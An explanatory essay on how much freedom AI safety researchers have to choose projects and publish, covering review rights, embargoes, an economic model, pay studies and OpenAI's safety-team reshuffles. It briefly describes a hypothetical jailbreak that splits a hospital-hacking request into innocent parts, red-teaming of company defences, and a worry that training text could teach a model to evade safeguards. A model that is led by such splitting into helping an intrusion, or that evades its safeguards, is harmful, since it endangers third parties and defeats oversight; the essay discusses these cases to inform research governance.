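# Research autonomy and publication freedom for AI safety researchers in companies, nonprofits, universities and government

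## What research autonomy and publication freedom consist of

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm, through misuse or malfunction, and how people can prevent it. Nearly everyone who does this research for a living has an employer with some say over what they study and publish. Research autonomy is a researcher's power to decide what to investigate and how. Publication freedom is the power to make the results public in the researcher's own words and without undue delay. A researcher can have much more of one than the other. For example, a company scientist may follow her own ideas for two years and then have the legal department block her paper, while a scientist on a government contract may have no choice of research question but be free to publish all the results.

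### Who employs safety researchers

Safety researchers work for four main types of employer. Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general AI models. Nonprofits are funded by grants, donations or fees, and some are third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a company's models or review its safety claims. Universities give their scholars academic freedom, the protected right to choose research questions and publish results without the institution's permission. Governments employ researchers as civil servants, for instance at the UK's AI Security Institute, and can classify information, which makes disclosing it an offence.

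Many people fit more than one of these descriptions. The most common combination is probably a professor who also works for a company. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019) discusses professors who spend only 50% or 20% of their working time at the university. It finds possible gains and losses in such ties. One possible loss it identifies is that the company may expect the professor to steer her own research, and perhaps her students', toward its product needs and deadlines.

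Such a professor has a conflict of interest because of her position, even if she never does anything wrong. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on computer processing of human language, defines a conflict as existing when someone must exercise judgment on another's behalf and has an interest that tends to make that judgment less reliable. It is hard to say how common this position is among AI safety researchers. For science as a whole, the same study cites an analysis of 22 million articles in which joint university and company affiliations were under 5% in every discipline.

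A nonprofit evaluator may also work inside a company for a time, on the company's own systems, while the nonprofit pays the salary. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) draws on an "embedded" exercise of this kind at Anthropic, in which the evaluator attacked the company's defences to find their weak points. An employer may also lend a researcher to another organisation as a secondee. For example, a university or company scientist might spend a year at a government institute. She may have to follow the host's rules on speaking in public while still owing her home employer confidentiality, and the two sets of duties may differ.

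### Why safety findings cause trouble

Employers in every field care about what their scientists publish, but safety research gives them more to worry about because its results often show that a product fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, lists developers' incentives to keep important information proprietary among the reasons AI risks are hard to manage.

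*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of what three companies had published, notes that some safety research also makes systems more capable, so a company that publishes it may give competitors an advantage. The review adds that companies may not want to go through the process of writing a paper. The lack of a paper is therefore weak evidence that anyone suppressed the research.

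A third difficulty is that some findings are themselves dangerous. A dual-use finding helps protect against harm but could also help cause it. For example, engineers need to know about a reliable way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards so that they can repair the model, but a criminal could use the same method. Biologists have dealt with this problem for longer. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, stricter rules on what federal money may pay for have now replaced the US government's policy on "dual use research of concern" in the life sciences. For AI, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute recommends "selective disclosure", according to a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An evaluator who follows this advice explains the purpose and method of a test but withholds details such as datasets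 on weapons or cyberattacks.

### Five decisions

People who talk about a researcher's "freedom" often run together five decisions, and different people may hold each of them.

Research autonomy begins with agenda control, the power to decide which questions people work on, who does the work and with what resources. A researcher, a manager or, in government, a minister may hold this power. Funders can hold part of it through restricted grants, which recipients may spend only on a named project, and partner companies can hold part of it by choosing which projects to join. Universities try to leave the choice of question to the scholar. At Syracuse University, no sponsor may direct a faculty member or student to perform a specific task, although a sponsorship agreement can require the researcher to complete the work described in the proposal.

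Research autonomy also depends on staff, computing power and access to models. Inside a company, managers allocate all three. Outside, a funder may pay for staff and computers, but the company that owns a model decides who can examine it beyond ordinary public use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) warns that outside safety researchers can lose even ordinary use if a company suspends their accounts for breaking the terms of service, and that researchers without connections may apply for access and never get a reply. The kind of access also matters. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks from AI, asks for versions of a model without safety filters so that it can measure what the model could do if someone got around them. A developer that supplied only the filtered version would limit what SecureBio could find, even if it never edited the report.

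Authors usually write the first draft, including the title, the wording of the claims and how strong they are, and any comparison with other products. Managers, lawyers, communications staff, co-authors at a partner company and funders may want changes, and the agreement determines whether they can insist. SecureBio keeps control of the analysis, interpretation and write-up in its public reports. Formal control does not remove every pressure, though. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected some of its judgment calls, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment.

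Release is another separate decision, and it can be partial. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) observes that most researchers and laboratories do not always publish a system that others can run, and often leave out the models, data or code needed for straightforward replication. They also choose which papers to promote. The author may make all these decisions, or the final decision may belong to a research director, the legal department, a sponsor with a contractual right or a government minister.

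The fifth decision concerns what a researcher says as a private person, whether in an interview, on social media or at a dinner. An employer can restrict this speech through a duty of confidentiality or a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of an employer or former employer. A nonprofit may need such limits to keep its access. In describing its confidentiality policy, METR (2026) says staff should base comments about AI developers only on public information. They may make specific points, for example that a company's safety framework lacks a component METR recommends, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping statements about what a company's models can do. METR also warns them about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

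British civil servants may need a minister's approval to speak to the media. In a parliamentary answer, *Civil Servants* (2025), the minister Georgia Gould quoted the rule that officials must clear in advance any public material that "draws on official information or experience". "Experience" could cover much of what a specialist has to say. *New Government rules mean civil servants need ministerial approval* (Turvill, 2015) reported an addition to the same code, which says the relevant minister should authorise all media contacts in advance unless officials have agreed a delegation or exemption. However, the head of the civil service has confirmed that scientific and medical experts can continue public and media engagements, according to *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public* (Markson, 2025).

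### Notice, comment and approval

Pre-publication review is an employer's or partner's examination of a text before it becomes public. The reviewer can have a right to be notified, to comment or to approve. Some writers use the phrase differently. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, used it to mean a serious discussion of the ethical implications of publishing, whoever holds it.

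Mara works for a company that sells a chatbot. She discovers that the chatbot will help a user break into a hospital's computer network if the user splits the request into twelve innocent-looking parts. The trick works in 40 of 100 trials. She writes a paper and puts the twelve prompts in an appendix.

If the company has only a right to notice, Mara sends the draft to the communications office a week ahead and publishes on schedule, whatever the office thinks of it. The office can use the week to prepare answers for journalists. If the company has a right to comment, its lawyer may also suggest changes. He points out that two of the successful trials used an outdated version of the chatbot, so Mara removes them and reports 38 successes in 98 trials. He also suggests changing "fails" to "may underperform", and she refuses. If the company has a right of approval, Mara cannot publish the paper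 until a vice-president signs it. She can still reject the softer verb, but the vice-president can then refuse to sign, and can do the same over any other suggested change.

A single word in a contract may determine whether a sponsor can block publication or only comment on it. The University of Texas System's *Publication Clause Checklist for Sponsored Research Agreements and Clinical Trial Agreements* advises staff to replace terms such as "approval" or "prior written consent" with "review". It also tells them to check the rest of the contract, because a clause that makes the results confidential or gives the sponsor ownership of the data could undercut the right to publish. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* policy rules out "veto or censorship authority" for sponsors but accepts a delay of up to 60 days for their comments. A university rule in the Ohio Administrative Code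 likewise rules out editorial control by sponsors and allows them up to 120 days to comment.

A single publication can involve more than one of these rights. METR sent the companies participating in its *Frontier Risk Report* a draft one week before the planned publication date, explicitly as notice, but still made small edits in response to their comments. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, but they had to approve the disclosure of their own non-public information.

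### Embargo, redaction and refusal

Review rights describe what a reviewer may do, which is distinct from what happens to the paper. Apart from immediate publication in full, a paper has three main possible outcomes.

An embargo is a fixed delay between when a work is finished and when its authors may release it. Suppose Mara finishes her paper on 1 March and the company tells her she can't publish it until 1 September. The text is unchanged, but by September the company may have repaired the chatbot or another researcher may have published the same discovery. Some delays have a specific legal purpose. The Ohio Attorney General's *Publication Rights* describes a standard research contract that gives the sponsor 30 days to look for patent problems and a further 60 days to deal with them.

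A redaction removes specific information from an otherwise public text, and its effect depends on which information is removed. If Mara's company removes the twelve prompts, readers still learn that the chatbot failed in 38 of 98 trials, but would-be attackers don't get instructions. Readers would learn only that some chatbot sometimes fails if the company instead removed the failure rate and the product's name. SecureBio's rules distinguish between these cases. SecureBio withholds hazardous information and protected intellectual property, but developers have no authority to make redactions that hide a model's performance or an unfavourable result. When SecureBio does redact, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

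Motives are harder to separate than types of information. Removing Mara's prompts protects hospitals, and it also spares the company from having many customers try the trick themselves. An outsider who sees the gap in the appendix cannot tell which motive led to the removal, and quite possibly both did.

A refusal keeps a paper from being published. A vice-president may reject it outright, but an embargo with no end date or repeated requests for one more experiment have the same effect for as long as they last. Refusals are much harder for outsiders to detect than redactions. Readers of a redacted paper may notice a gap or find a statement about it, but outsiders usually have no reason to suspect that an unpublished paper exists.

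### Rules, practices and allegations

Because refusals leave little public trace, much of what outsiders know about publication limits comes from two kinds of evidence: documents that set out the rules and people's accounts of their own experiences.

A written rule is a term in a contract, policy or law. It establishes what somebody may or must do, but not how often they do it. For example, the published British rules on public speaking don't show how often officials get permission. They require officials to clear material in advance, but the government decides requests case by case, using informal internal guidance that Gould said it had no plans to publish. In March 2026 her colleague Nick Thomas-Symonds said in another answer, *Civil Servants* (2026), that updated guidance was still being developed and that the government would confirm its publication plans later.

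A practice reported by staff is what current or former employees say usually happens, which can be stricter or looser than the written rule. The reliability of their accounts depends on how many people describe the practice, whether they saw it themselves and how recently they worked there. People with a grievance may also be more willing to talk than people with a good job. An allegation is a claim that a specific person or organisation did something improper on a specific occasion. The accused may dispute it, and nobody has independently established that it is true.

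Suppose a company's written policy lets managers comment on papers but not block them. Five employees say that, in their experience, nobody publishes without the vice-president's agreement. Their colleague Mara says the vice-president blocked her paper to protect a product launch, and the vice-president says the experiments were unfinished. The policy could be genuine and the five employees could be right about what happens in practice, and Mara could still be wrong about the vice-president's motive.

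## Why some employers grant scientific freedom and others pay to withhold it

Mara's company could have promised in her contract never to choose her projects or block her papers. Universities make roughly that promise to their scholars. A company that made it would lose the power to reassign Mara to more profitable work, but it might be able to hire her for less, because many scientists will accept lower pay in return for freedom. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models this trade-off mathematically. Its main example is biotechnology, and only part of the model applies to safety research.

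### A model of freedom and control

In the model, an idea must pass through a fixed number of stages before anyone can sell a product based on it. At each stage, a scientist can take one of two paths. The practical path moves the idea to the next stage with probability p. The alternative path never does, though the scientist may find it more interesting or expect more prestige from it.

Nobody knows which path the scientist will prefer until she has studied the idea. She will prefer the practical path with probability α. A university scientist follows her preference, so her chance of success is α × p. A company scientist must take the practical path even if she dislikes it, so her chance of success is p.

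She wants compensation for that. Let z be the dollar cost to her of having to work on the path she likes less. She faces this cost with probability 1 − α, so the company must add (1 − α) × z to the ordinary wage. For example, if z is $100,000 and she would have chosen the practical path 40% of the time anyway, the extra pay is $60,000.

A company can't avoid the extra pay by promising to leave a researcher alone. Once she's hired, her manager has the authority to insist on the practical path, for instance by buying only the equipment it requires, and she knows this when she negotiates her salary. Aghion and colleagues see universities as a way to make the promise believable. They suggest university administrators have less reason to interfere because their pay doesn't depend on profits.

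Now let Π be the value of reaching the next stage. The expected return from employing one scientist is:

Directed: p × Π − wage − (1 − α) × z

Free: α × p × Π − wage

The ordinary wage is the same in both cases, so it drops out of the comparison. Freedom is the better arrangement when the saving in pay is larger than the loss in expected value:

(1 − α) × z > (1 − α) × p × Π

Dividing both sides by 1 − α leaves z > p × Π. The employer gains from control only when the scientist would have chosen the other path, and the extra pay covers only those occasions, so how often they occur doesn't affect the answer.

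Suppose that p is 0.5, α is 0.4 and the extra pay is 2 units of money. Control then raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5. That gain of 0.3 justifies the extra pay only if the next stage is worth at least 2 ÷ 0.3, or about 6.7 units. The employer should direct the scientist if the next stage is worth more than this threshold, and otherwise leave her free. The extra pay is 60% of z, so z is about 3.3 here. If z were 2, the extra pay would be 1.2 and the threshold would be 4.

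### Why early research favours freedom

An idea becomes more valuable as it gets closer to sale, because fewer things can still go wrong. For example, suppose a four-stage idea will be worth 32 units when finished. The probabilities and the extra pay of 2 stay the same, and the ordinary wage is zero to simplify the sums. The calculation works backwards from the last stage, because the value of success at stage 3 is what the employer can expect from stage 4.

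| Stage | Value of success (Π) | Expected return if directed | Expected return if free | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 14 | 6.4 | Directed |
| 3 | 14 | 5 | 2.8 | Directed |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | Free |
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.2 | Free |

A company that directed all four stages would expect to lose 1.75 units, so it would never start the project. The project is worth starting only if the scientist is free during the first stage, and its expected value is highest, at 0.2 units, if she is also free during the second. Aghion and colleagues also prove that an idea should never move from control back to freedom, even if some stages are much harder than others.

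A company that takes over a project too early can also hire fewer scientists than a university would. In one of their examples, an eight-stage project has a 7.8% chance of reaching the market if universities handle the first three stages, but only 4.4% if a company takes over after the first, partly because the company would hire only about two scientists for the second. The example sets academic wages at zero, which exaggerates the difference, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

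The case for freedom is stronger if the alternative path sometimes leads to a new line of research. The employer should then add the expected value of those new lines to z and wait longer before taking control. In the model, a company ignores these new lines because they are too far from a product to cover its higher salaries.

Aghion and colleagues mention that some companies, such as 3M and Google, apparently let certain employees spend one day a week on their own interests. Their explanation is that a manager must put in effort to find out which path is more profitable. That effort is worth more when a product is close, so the same company may leave a researcher alone during early exploration and supervise her closely before a launch.

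### Where safety research doesn't fit

The model fits some safety research well. A method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably also improves the product, so a company has an ordinary commercial reason to direct the final stages of the work. But several of the model's assumptions fail for research on how a chatbot could harm people who never use it.

Aghion and colleagues deliberately assumed that the employer receives the full value of a success. Economists had long argued that companies underinvest in basic research because other people share the benefits, and Aghion and colleagues wanted to show that universities could be useful even without that problem. But the problem does arise in safety research. Suppose Mara's discovery would save hospitals 20 units of damage and save her company 3 units in legal costs. The company would compare only the 3 units with her salary.

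The model also assumes that success never hurts the employer. Suppose Mara's discovery would cost the company 5 units in lost sales. Its net gain would be −2, so it would not want her to succeed even if she worked for free. If it had control, it would move her to something else. Freedom could therefore be better for the public even at a late stage, for reasons unrelated to her salary. A simple reading of the model would still favour control, because the public value of 20 is far above the threshold of 6.7.

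The company may still want to know about the failure, since it would be worse to learn about it from a criminal. In that case it would want Mara to do the research and keep the results private. The model can't represent this preference, because it assumes that university scientists both choose their research and publish it, while company scientists do neither. The cost z covers only the unpleasantness of doing work the scientist wouldn't have chosen. A model of safety research would need a separate cost for not being allowed to publish.

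The model's assumption that free and directed scientists are equally likely to succeed on the practical path may also be wrong, because a safety researcher outside a frontier company may have less computing power and poorer access to models. If her chance of success on that path were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from 6.7 to about 4.8, and company control would be better for more projects. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cost of data, specialised hardware and large-scale computing has shifted the advantage in AI research generally away from universities.

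### How much pay scientists give up for freedom

The model depends on scientists accepting lower pay in return for freedom. This is hard to check by comparing salaries because the best scientists can often get both high pay and freedom. If an outstanding biologist earns $120,000 in a job that lets her publish and an average one earns $100,000 in a job that doesn't, permission to publish appears to raise pay.

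Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared different job offers made to the same person, so differences in ability can't explain why one employer offers more than another. According to *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture notes by Williams (2015), Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral position at leading medical centres and universities. His main sample had 164 offers to 66 people. He asked about the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it encouraged publication, and whether the scientist could continue existing projects.

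When Stern compared offers across different people, science-oriented employers seemed to pay slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. When he compared offers to the same person, science-oriented employers paid about 20% less. He found a similar pattern after removing university jobs, so the result doesn't simply reflect low academic salaries.

The sample was small and came entirely from biology. According to Williams, the three kinds of freedom also tended to occur together, which makes it difficult to say how much of the 20% was for permission to publish and how much was for choosing one's own projects. The method requires that the offers were equally serious. Stern tested this by comparing accepted and rejected offers and found no sign of a problem.

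The discount might understate how much scientists value freedom. Stern points out that a company may benefit from open science, because researchers who take part in it can learn about useful discoveries earlier. If the company passes some of that benefit to its scientists as higher pay, the observed discount is smaller than the pay they would have given up for freedom. Aghion and colleagues add that the method can't count people who would never consider a company job. Scientists who value freedom so much that they would refuse such a job at any salary never receive the pair of offers needed to measure that value.

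Scientists may accept lower pay now because publications signal their ability to future employers. They would then be investing in their careers, and might want higher pay later to make up for it.

The amount of pay that scientists would give up to be able to publish also varies widely around the average. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in their publishing opportunities. Some would give up publishing for no extra pay, and a few even seemed to regard it as a burden. More able scientists tended to want more money to give it up, mainly because they cared more about publishing. The answers were hypothetical, and people may behave differently when they have a real offer.

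*Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) studied a wider group of more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Some of them were also unwilling to give up publishing, but their preferences matter less to a company that can fill its posts with people who don't mind. If a company needs ten researchers and thirty qualified candidates have no interest in publishing, it can forbid publication and pay nothing extra, even if a hundred other candidates would have demanded an extra $50,000. Sauermann and Roach warn that such a company may end up with less able scientists and is unlikely to recruit the best ones. This gives even a secretive company a commercial reason to allow some papers.

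Scientists also form preferences for academia or industry before any employer makes an offer. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that doctoral students who preferred industry cared less about academic science and more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred universities. These differences can distort comparisons of the two sectors. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* finds that the gap between academic and industrial pay falls from 28% to 13% after adjusting for self-selection and personal characteristics. It also estimates that academic scientists could earn more in industry if they spent more time on development and less on research, so part of the gap probably reflects the kind of work people do.

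### What high pay for AI researchers measures

The pay gap is much larger in AI. Akcigit and colleagues linked publication records to US employment data for 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. They compared people who left a university for industry with people who moved from one university to another, since both groups had shown they were willing to change jobs. Those who went to industry earned 63% more than those who changed universities, compared with 23% more for scientists in all fields.

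The researchers who left also published about 65% fewer papers a year by the third year after the move, while their patents rose by 530%. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, used a later version of the model to predict a similar pattern, in which private researchers would concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents. But the drop in papers doesn't show how many papers companies blocked. Some researchers may have worked on products that gave them nothing to publish, and others may have stopped caring about publishing.

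The history of AI salaries makes it unlikely that the 63% is compensation for lost freedom. Between 2001 and 2021, the annual earnings needed to be in the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, adjusted for inflation. In universities, they rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap therefore grew about fivefold, and nothing suggests that researchers' dislike of supervision grew by a similar amount. Akcigit and colleagues connect the gap's growth to the breakthroughs in image recognition around 2012, which made AI skills much more valuable to companies.

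A university job and a company job also differ in teaching duties, job security, computing power and the value of the work to the employer. Suppose a safety researcher has a university offer of $120,000 and two company offers for the same work. One company would pay $500,000 and forbid her to publish, and the other would pay $450,000 and let her publish freely. Permission to publish costs her $50,000. The $330,000 difference between the university's offer and the more open company's has nothing to do with publication. Akcigit and colleagues can't make this comparison because they did not observe which employers allowed publication.

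Some researchers have avoided the choice by working for both kinds of employer. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research lab often let established academics keep a university post, at least part-time, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Akcigit and colleagues found that more university AI researchers held second jobs in 2017–2021 than in earlier years. Professors who spoke to Fortune disagreed about whether joint posts with companies have since become less common.

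## How frontier companies decide what their safety researchers work on

Before a company researcher picks a project, executives set the company's priorities and senior managers divide the work among teams. Team leaders then need staff, computing power and a place for their work in the next product. These decisions may make some projects easy and others nearly impossible.

### From company priorities to team mandates

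A company's priorities can affect safety research without dictating what researchers study. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants employees to spend less time on "side quests" and more on ChatGPT, the company's main product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). This gives safety researchers' managers a reason to prefer projects that help ChatGPT.

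Managers turn priorities into assignments for teams. In 2023, OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division with three teams (*OpenAI split its trust and safety team*, 2023). Safety Systems worked on the safe deployment of models. Superalignment worked on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, for systems more intelligent than humans. Preparedness assessed the risks of the large models that products are built on.

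A researcher who wanted to study whether chatbots lie would probably have looked at lies ChatGPT's users might encounter if she worked in Safety Systems. In Superalignment, she might have looked for ways to catch a future system lying when it was smarter than the people testing it. Preparedness would have been more interested in whether a new model could deceive people well enough to cause a disaster.

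Some mandates are much broader. A job posting quoted in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* describes OpenAI's Alignment team as developing methods that make AI follow human intent in many situations, including hostile and high-stakes ones. Most technical safety research would fit that description, so the team's leaders have a lot of room to choose projects. But a job posting is an advertisement, so it's weak evidence of what people do once they arrive.

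### What fits into the next model

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, gave a more detailed account in a December 2025 interview with Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most things a human mind can.) Shah said he was speaking for himself and not for Google.

Shah mainly argues that changing a model is difficult even when nobody objects. Google DeepMind has to produce a single set of weights, the numbers that determine how its Gemini model behaves. Those weights have to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions and speaking many languages. A change in training that makes Gemini safer may unexpectedly make it worse at something else. Checking for such effects takes a long time, so the company can make only a few safety changes at once.

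Suppose Shah's team has twenty good ideas and the company has time to test three of them before the next model. The other seventeen will have to wait, even if every executive likes them. Choosing which three to test is a form of agenda control, but it would be misleading to say the company suppressed the rest.

A company is also more likely to use a researcher's idea if it works as a filter outside the model than if it requires different training, because engineers can update a filter fairly quickly and aim it at a specific problem without touching the weights. Shah advises people who want a company to adopt a safety measure to think of the company as apathetic rather than hostile, and to explain exactly what it needs to do and why this won't harm its other priorities.

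These difficulties have changed whom Shah wants to hire. He says his team has plenty of ideas and, over the last year or two, has needed more people who will build the obvious thing and get it into the product, and fewer who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. A team that hires more software engineers will probably do less exploratory research, even if its formal mandate stays the same.

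Testing before releases also takes up time. Google DeepMind tests its models for current harms before every launch. For instance, it checks whether a model will help write a suicide note or incite violence. Shah says the company won't launch a model if the results are bad enough. Someone has to run these tests when a launch is due, whatever other work they had planned. Shah thinks the safety community overemphasises testing before release, but he makes an exception for this kind of bad behaviour because it can change a lot between versions.

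### Room for a researcher's own ideas

Within these limits, some company researchers seem to have a lot of freedom. Outside observers have described DeepMind's safety staff as fairly free to choose their projects while using the company's resources. Shah points out that DeepMind had an AGI safety team well before he joined, though it didn't need to spend money on one. Neel Nanda leads a team there that studies mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out why models do what they do. According to 80,000 Hours, the field has grown from perhaps a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years, and Nanda was among those who did most to build it.

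But Shah and Nanda both run teams, so they help make the decisions that junior researchers have to follow. A new employee at the same company might describe much less freedom.

Shah also gives a reason not to fix research plans too far ahead. Two or three years before the interview, many safety researchers wanted to add more alignment research to the text companies train their models on, so that the models could help with that research. Opinion has since moved towards removing such text, because a model might learn from it to imitate a malicious AI, or learn about the safeguards it would have to evade. A company that had committed to adding the text would now be doing something its own experts considered unwise.

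This is a good argument for letting plans change, but it leaves open who should change them. A university scholar can abandon a bad idea without a manager who has the power to abandon it for her. A company that is free to drop mistaken projects can also drop sound ones that have become inconvenient.

### When the team disappears

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, for use over four years. The amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's total computing power later grew fivefold, the team's allocation would be only 4% of it.

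The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it, saying it was integrating the work into its wider research. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also said that safety culture had taken second place to "shiny products" (Adnkronos, *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*). Leike knew the team's situation first-hand, though he was also leaving in a dispute. Outsiders can't easily check his claim about computing power, because companies rarely publish how they divide it among teams.

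OpenAI and Leike could both be right. Researchers may have continued parts of the work elsewhere in the company, but there was no longer a team leader whose job was to demand computing power for it.

OpenAI's decision to disband its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 probably had less effect on research, though it sounds similar. OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. According to The Indian Express' *After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission alignment team*, a spokesperson described the team as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the mission, and said the work continued throughout the company.

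The Indian Express put the closure in a less flattering context, noting that OpenAI had restructured as a for-profit company and had already dissolved two other teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. The similar names of the Alignment and Mission Alignment teams have caused confusion. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* calls Joshua Achiam the former head of OpenAI's Alignment team, whereas Platformer reports that he led Mission Alignment. If Platformer and OpenAI are right about the team's purpose, its closure is weak evidence about technical alignment research. The closure did change Achiam's own agenda, since he became "chief futurist" and was to study how the world would change in response to AI.

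A larger reorganisation followed in July 2026, when OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of that month and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this, saying it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety (ETV Bharat, 2026, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*). The Next Web notes that nobody disputes the new division of work, so the disagreement is largely about whether a Preparedness team still exists.

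There are reasonable arguments for and against dividing the work. The Next Web suggests that warnings filed with a central team can be ignored, and that specialists may achieve more sitting next to the engineers. But no single team now sees all the risks, and the people who assess them work in teams that also ship the product. A biologist might get a safeguard into a model more quickly under the new arrangement, but a researcher who wanted to study how an attacker could combine biology and hacking might find that neither group regarded the project as its job.

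OpenAI could evidently still hold back a model after the change. In early August, it slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities, though The Next Web says OpenAI has not disclosed who made that decision.

Changes of leadership can also disrupt a research agenda. Dylan Scandinaro ran Preparedness at OpenAI for about five months before he moved to research on self-improving AI. An earlier head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left to join a team working on healthcare applications, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, says the repeated reshuffles have frustrated staff. All these cases come from OpenAI, which gets a lot of press coverage, so they don't show that research agendas are less stable there than at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

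### Counting what companies and universities publish

Interviews and news reports cover only a few teams. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers to compare five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). Its data contain 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025.

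The study identified safety and reliability papers in two stages. A search of titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "evaluation" and "trust" removed about half the papers. An OpenAI language model then checked the rest and rejected about two-thirds of them, leaving 795 papers from universities and 383 from companies, 1,178 in total. The model also put each paper into one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, or privacy and security.

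Strauss and colleagues then adjusted for shared authorship. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half a paper and half the citations. On this measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI research and 12% of the universities'.

Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Universities received far more of the citations for research on ethics and bias. Companies paid little attention to policy or to the effects of products already in use, and Strauss and colleagues consider the neglect of those effects the most serious gap. In a separate keyword search, they found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers on generative AI dealt with a set of high-risk uses and problems.

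The 4% and 6% figures don't show the large differences between topics. Each percentage in this table is a share of all that group's generative AI papers, after the adjustment for authorship.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
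| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Medicine and misinformation account for most of the gap between the two groups. Companies devoted twice the share of their papers to accuracy, which is unsurprising because customers dislike chatbots that make things up. The shares for persuasion and flattery are almost the same. But the numbers are small, and a keyword search will miss papers that use different words.

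The citation gap is much larger. After the adjustment, universities had published 3,578 papers with 78,858 citations, and companies had published 1,527 papers with 119,845 citations. Company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. The gap remained after Strauss and colleagues allowed for topic. They estimated that a company paper had about a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with no more than about 2% for a university paper.

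Citations measure how much attention research gets, which isn't quite the same as its quality. A few famous papers can dominate the totals. The data omit one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised the company's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters. Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites for extra papers but not Meta's, so they probably understate the companies' influence.

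The classification allowed each paper only one category, so some papers on flattery and persuasion ended up under alignment. Strauss and colleagues are inconsistent about which model did the sorting, and they report no error rate for it. I trust the broad contrast between alignment and ethics more than a difference of a few papers.

### Why the topics differ

A count of published papers doesn't show what researchers worked on but never released. Suppose one company runs ten studies of whether its chatbot manipulates users and publishes one, while another runs a single study and publishes it. Both companies have one paper in the count, although the first withheld nine studies.

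Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's risks and tests when they release it. If a researcher spent most of the year testing models for persuasion but contributed only to system cards, her work would not appear in the data.

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies are publishing less, particularly Google DeepMind, whose output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They say the company may have published less to protect its competitive position, or because it changed from a pure research laboratory into one that also runs the Gemini product. But output also fell at Microsoft and three of the universities they studied, so company secrecy may not be the only cause.

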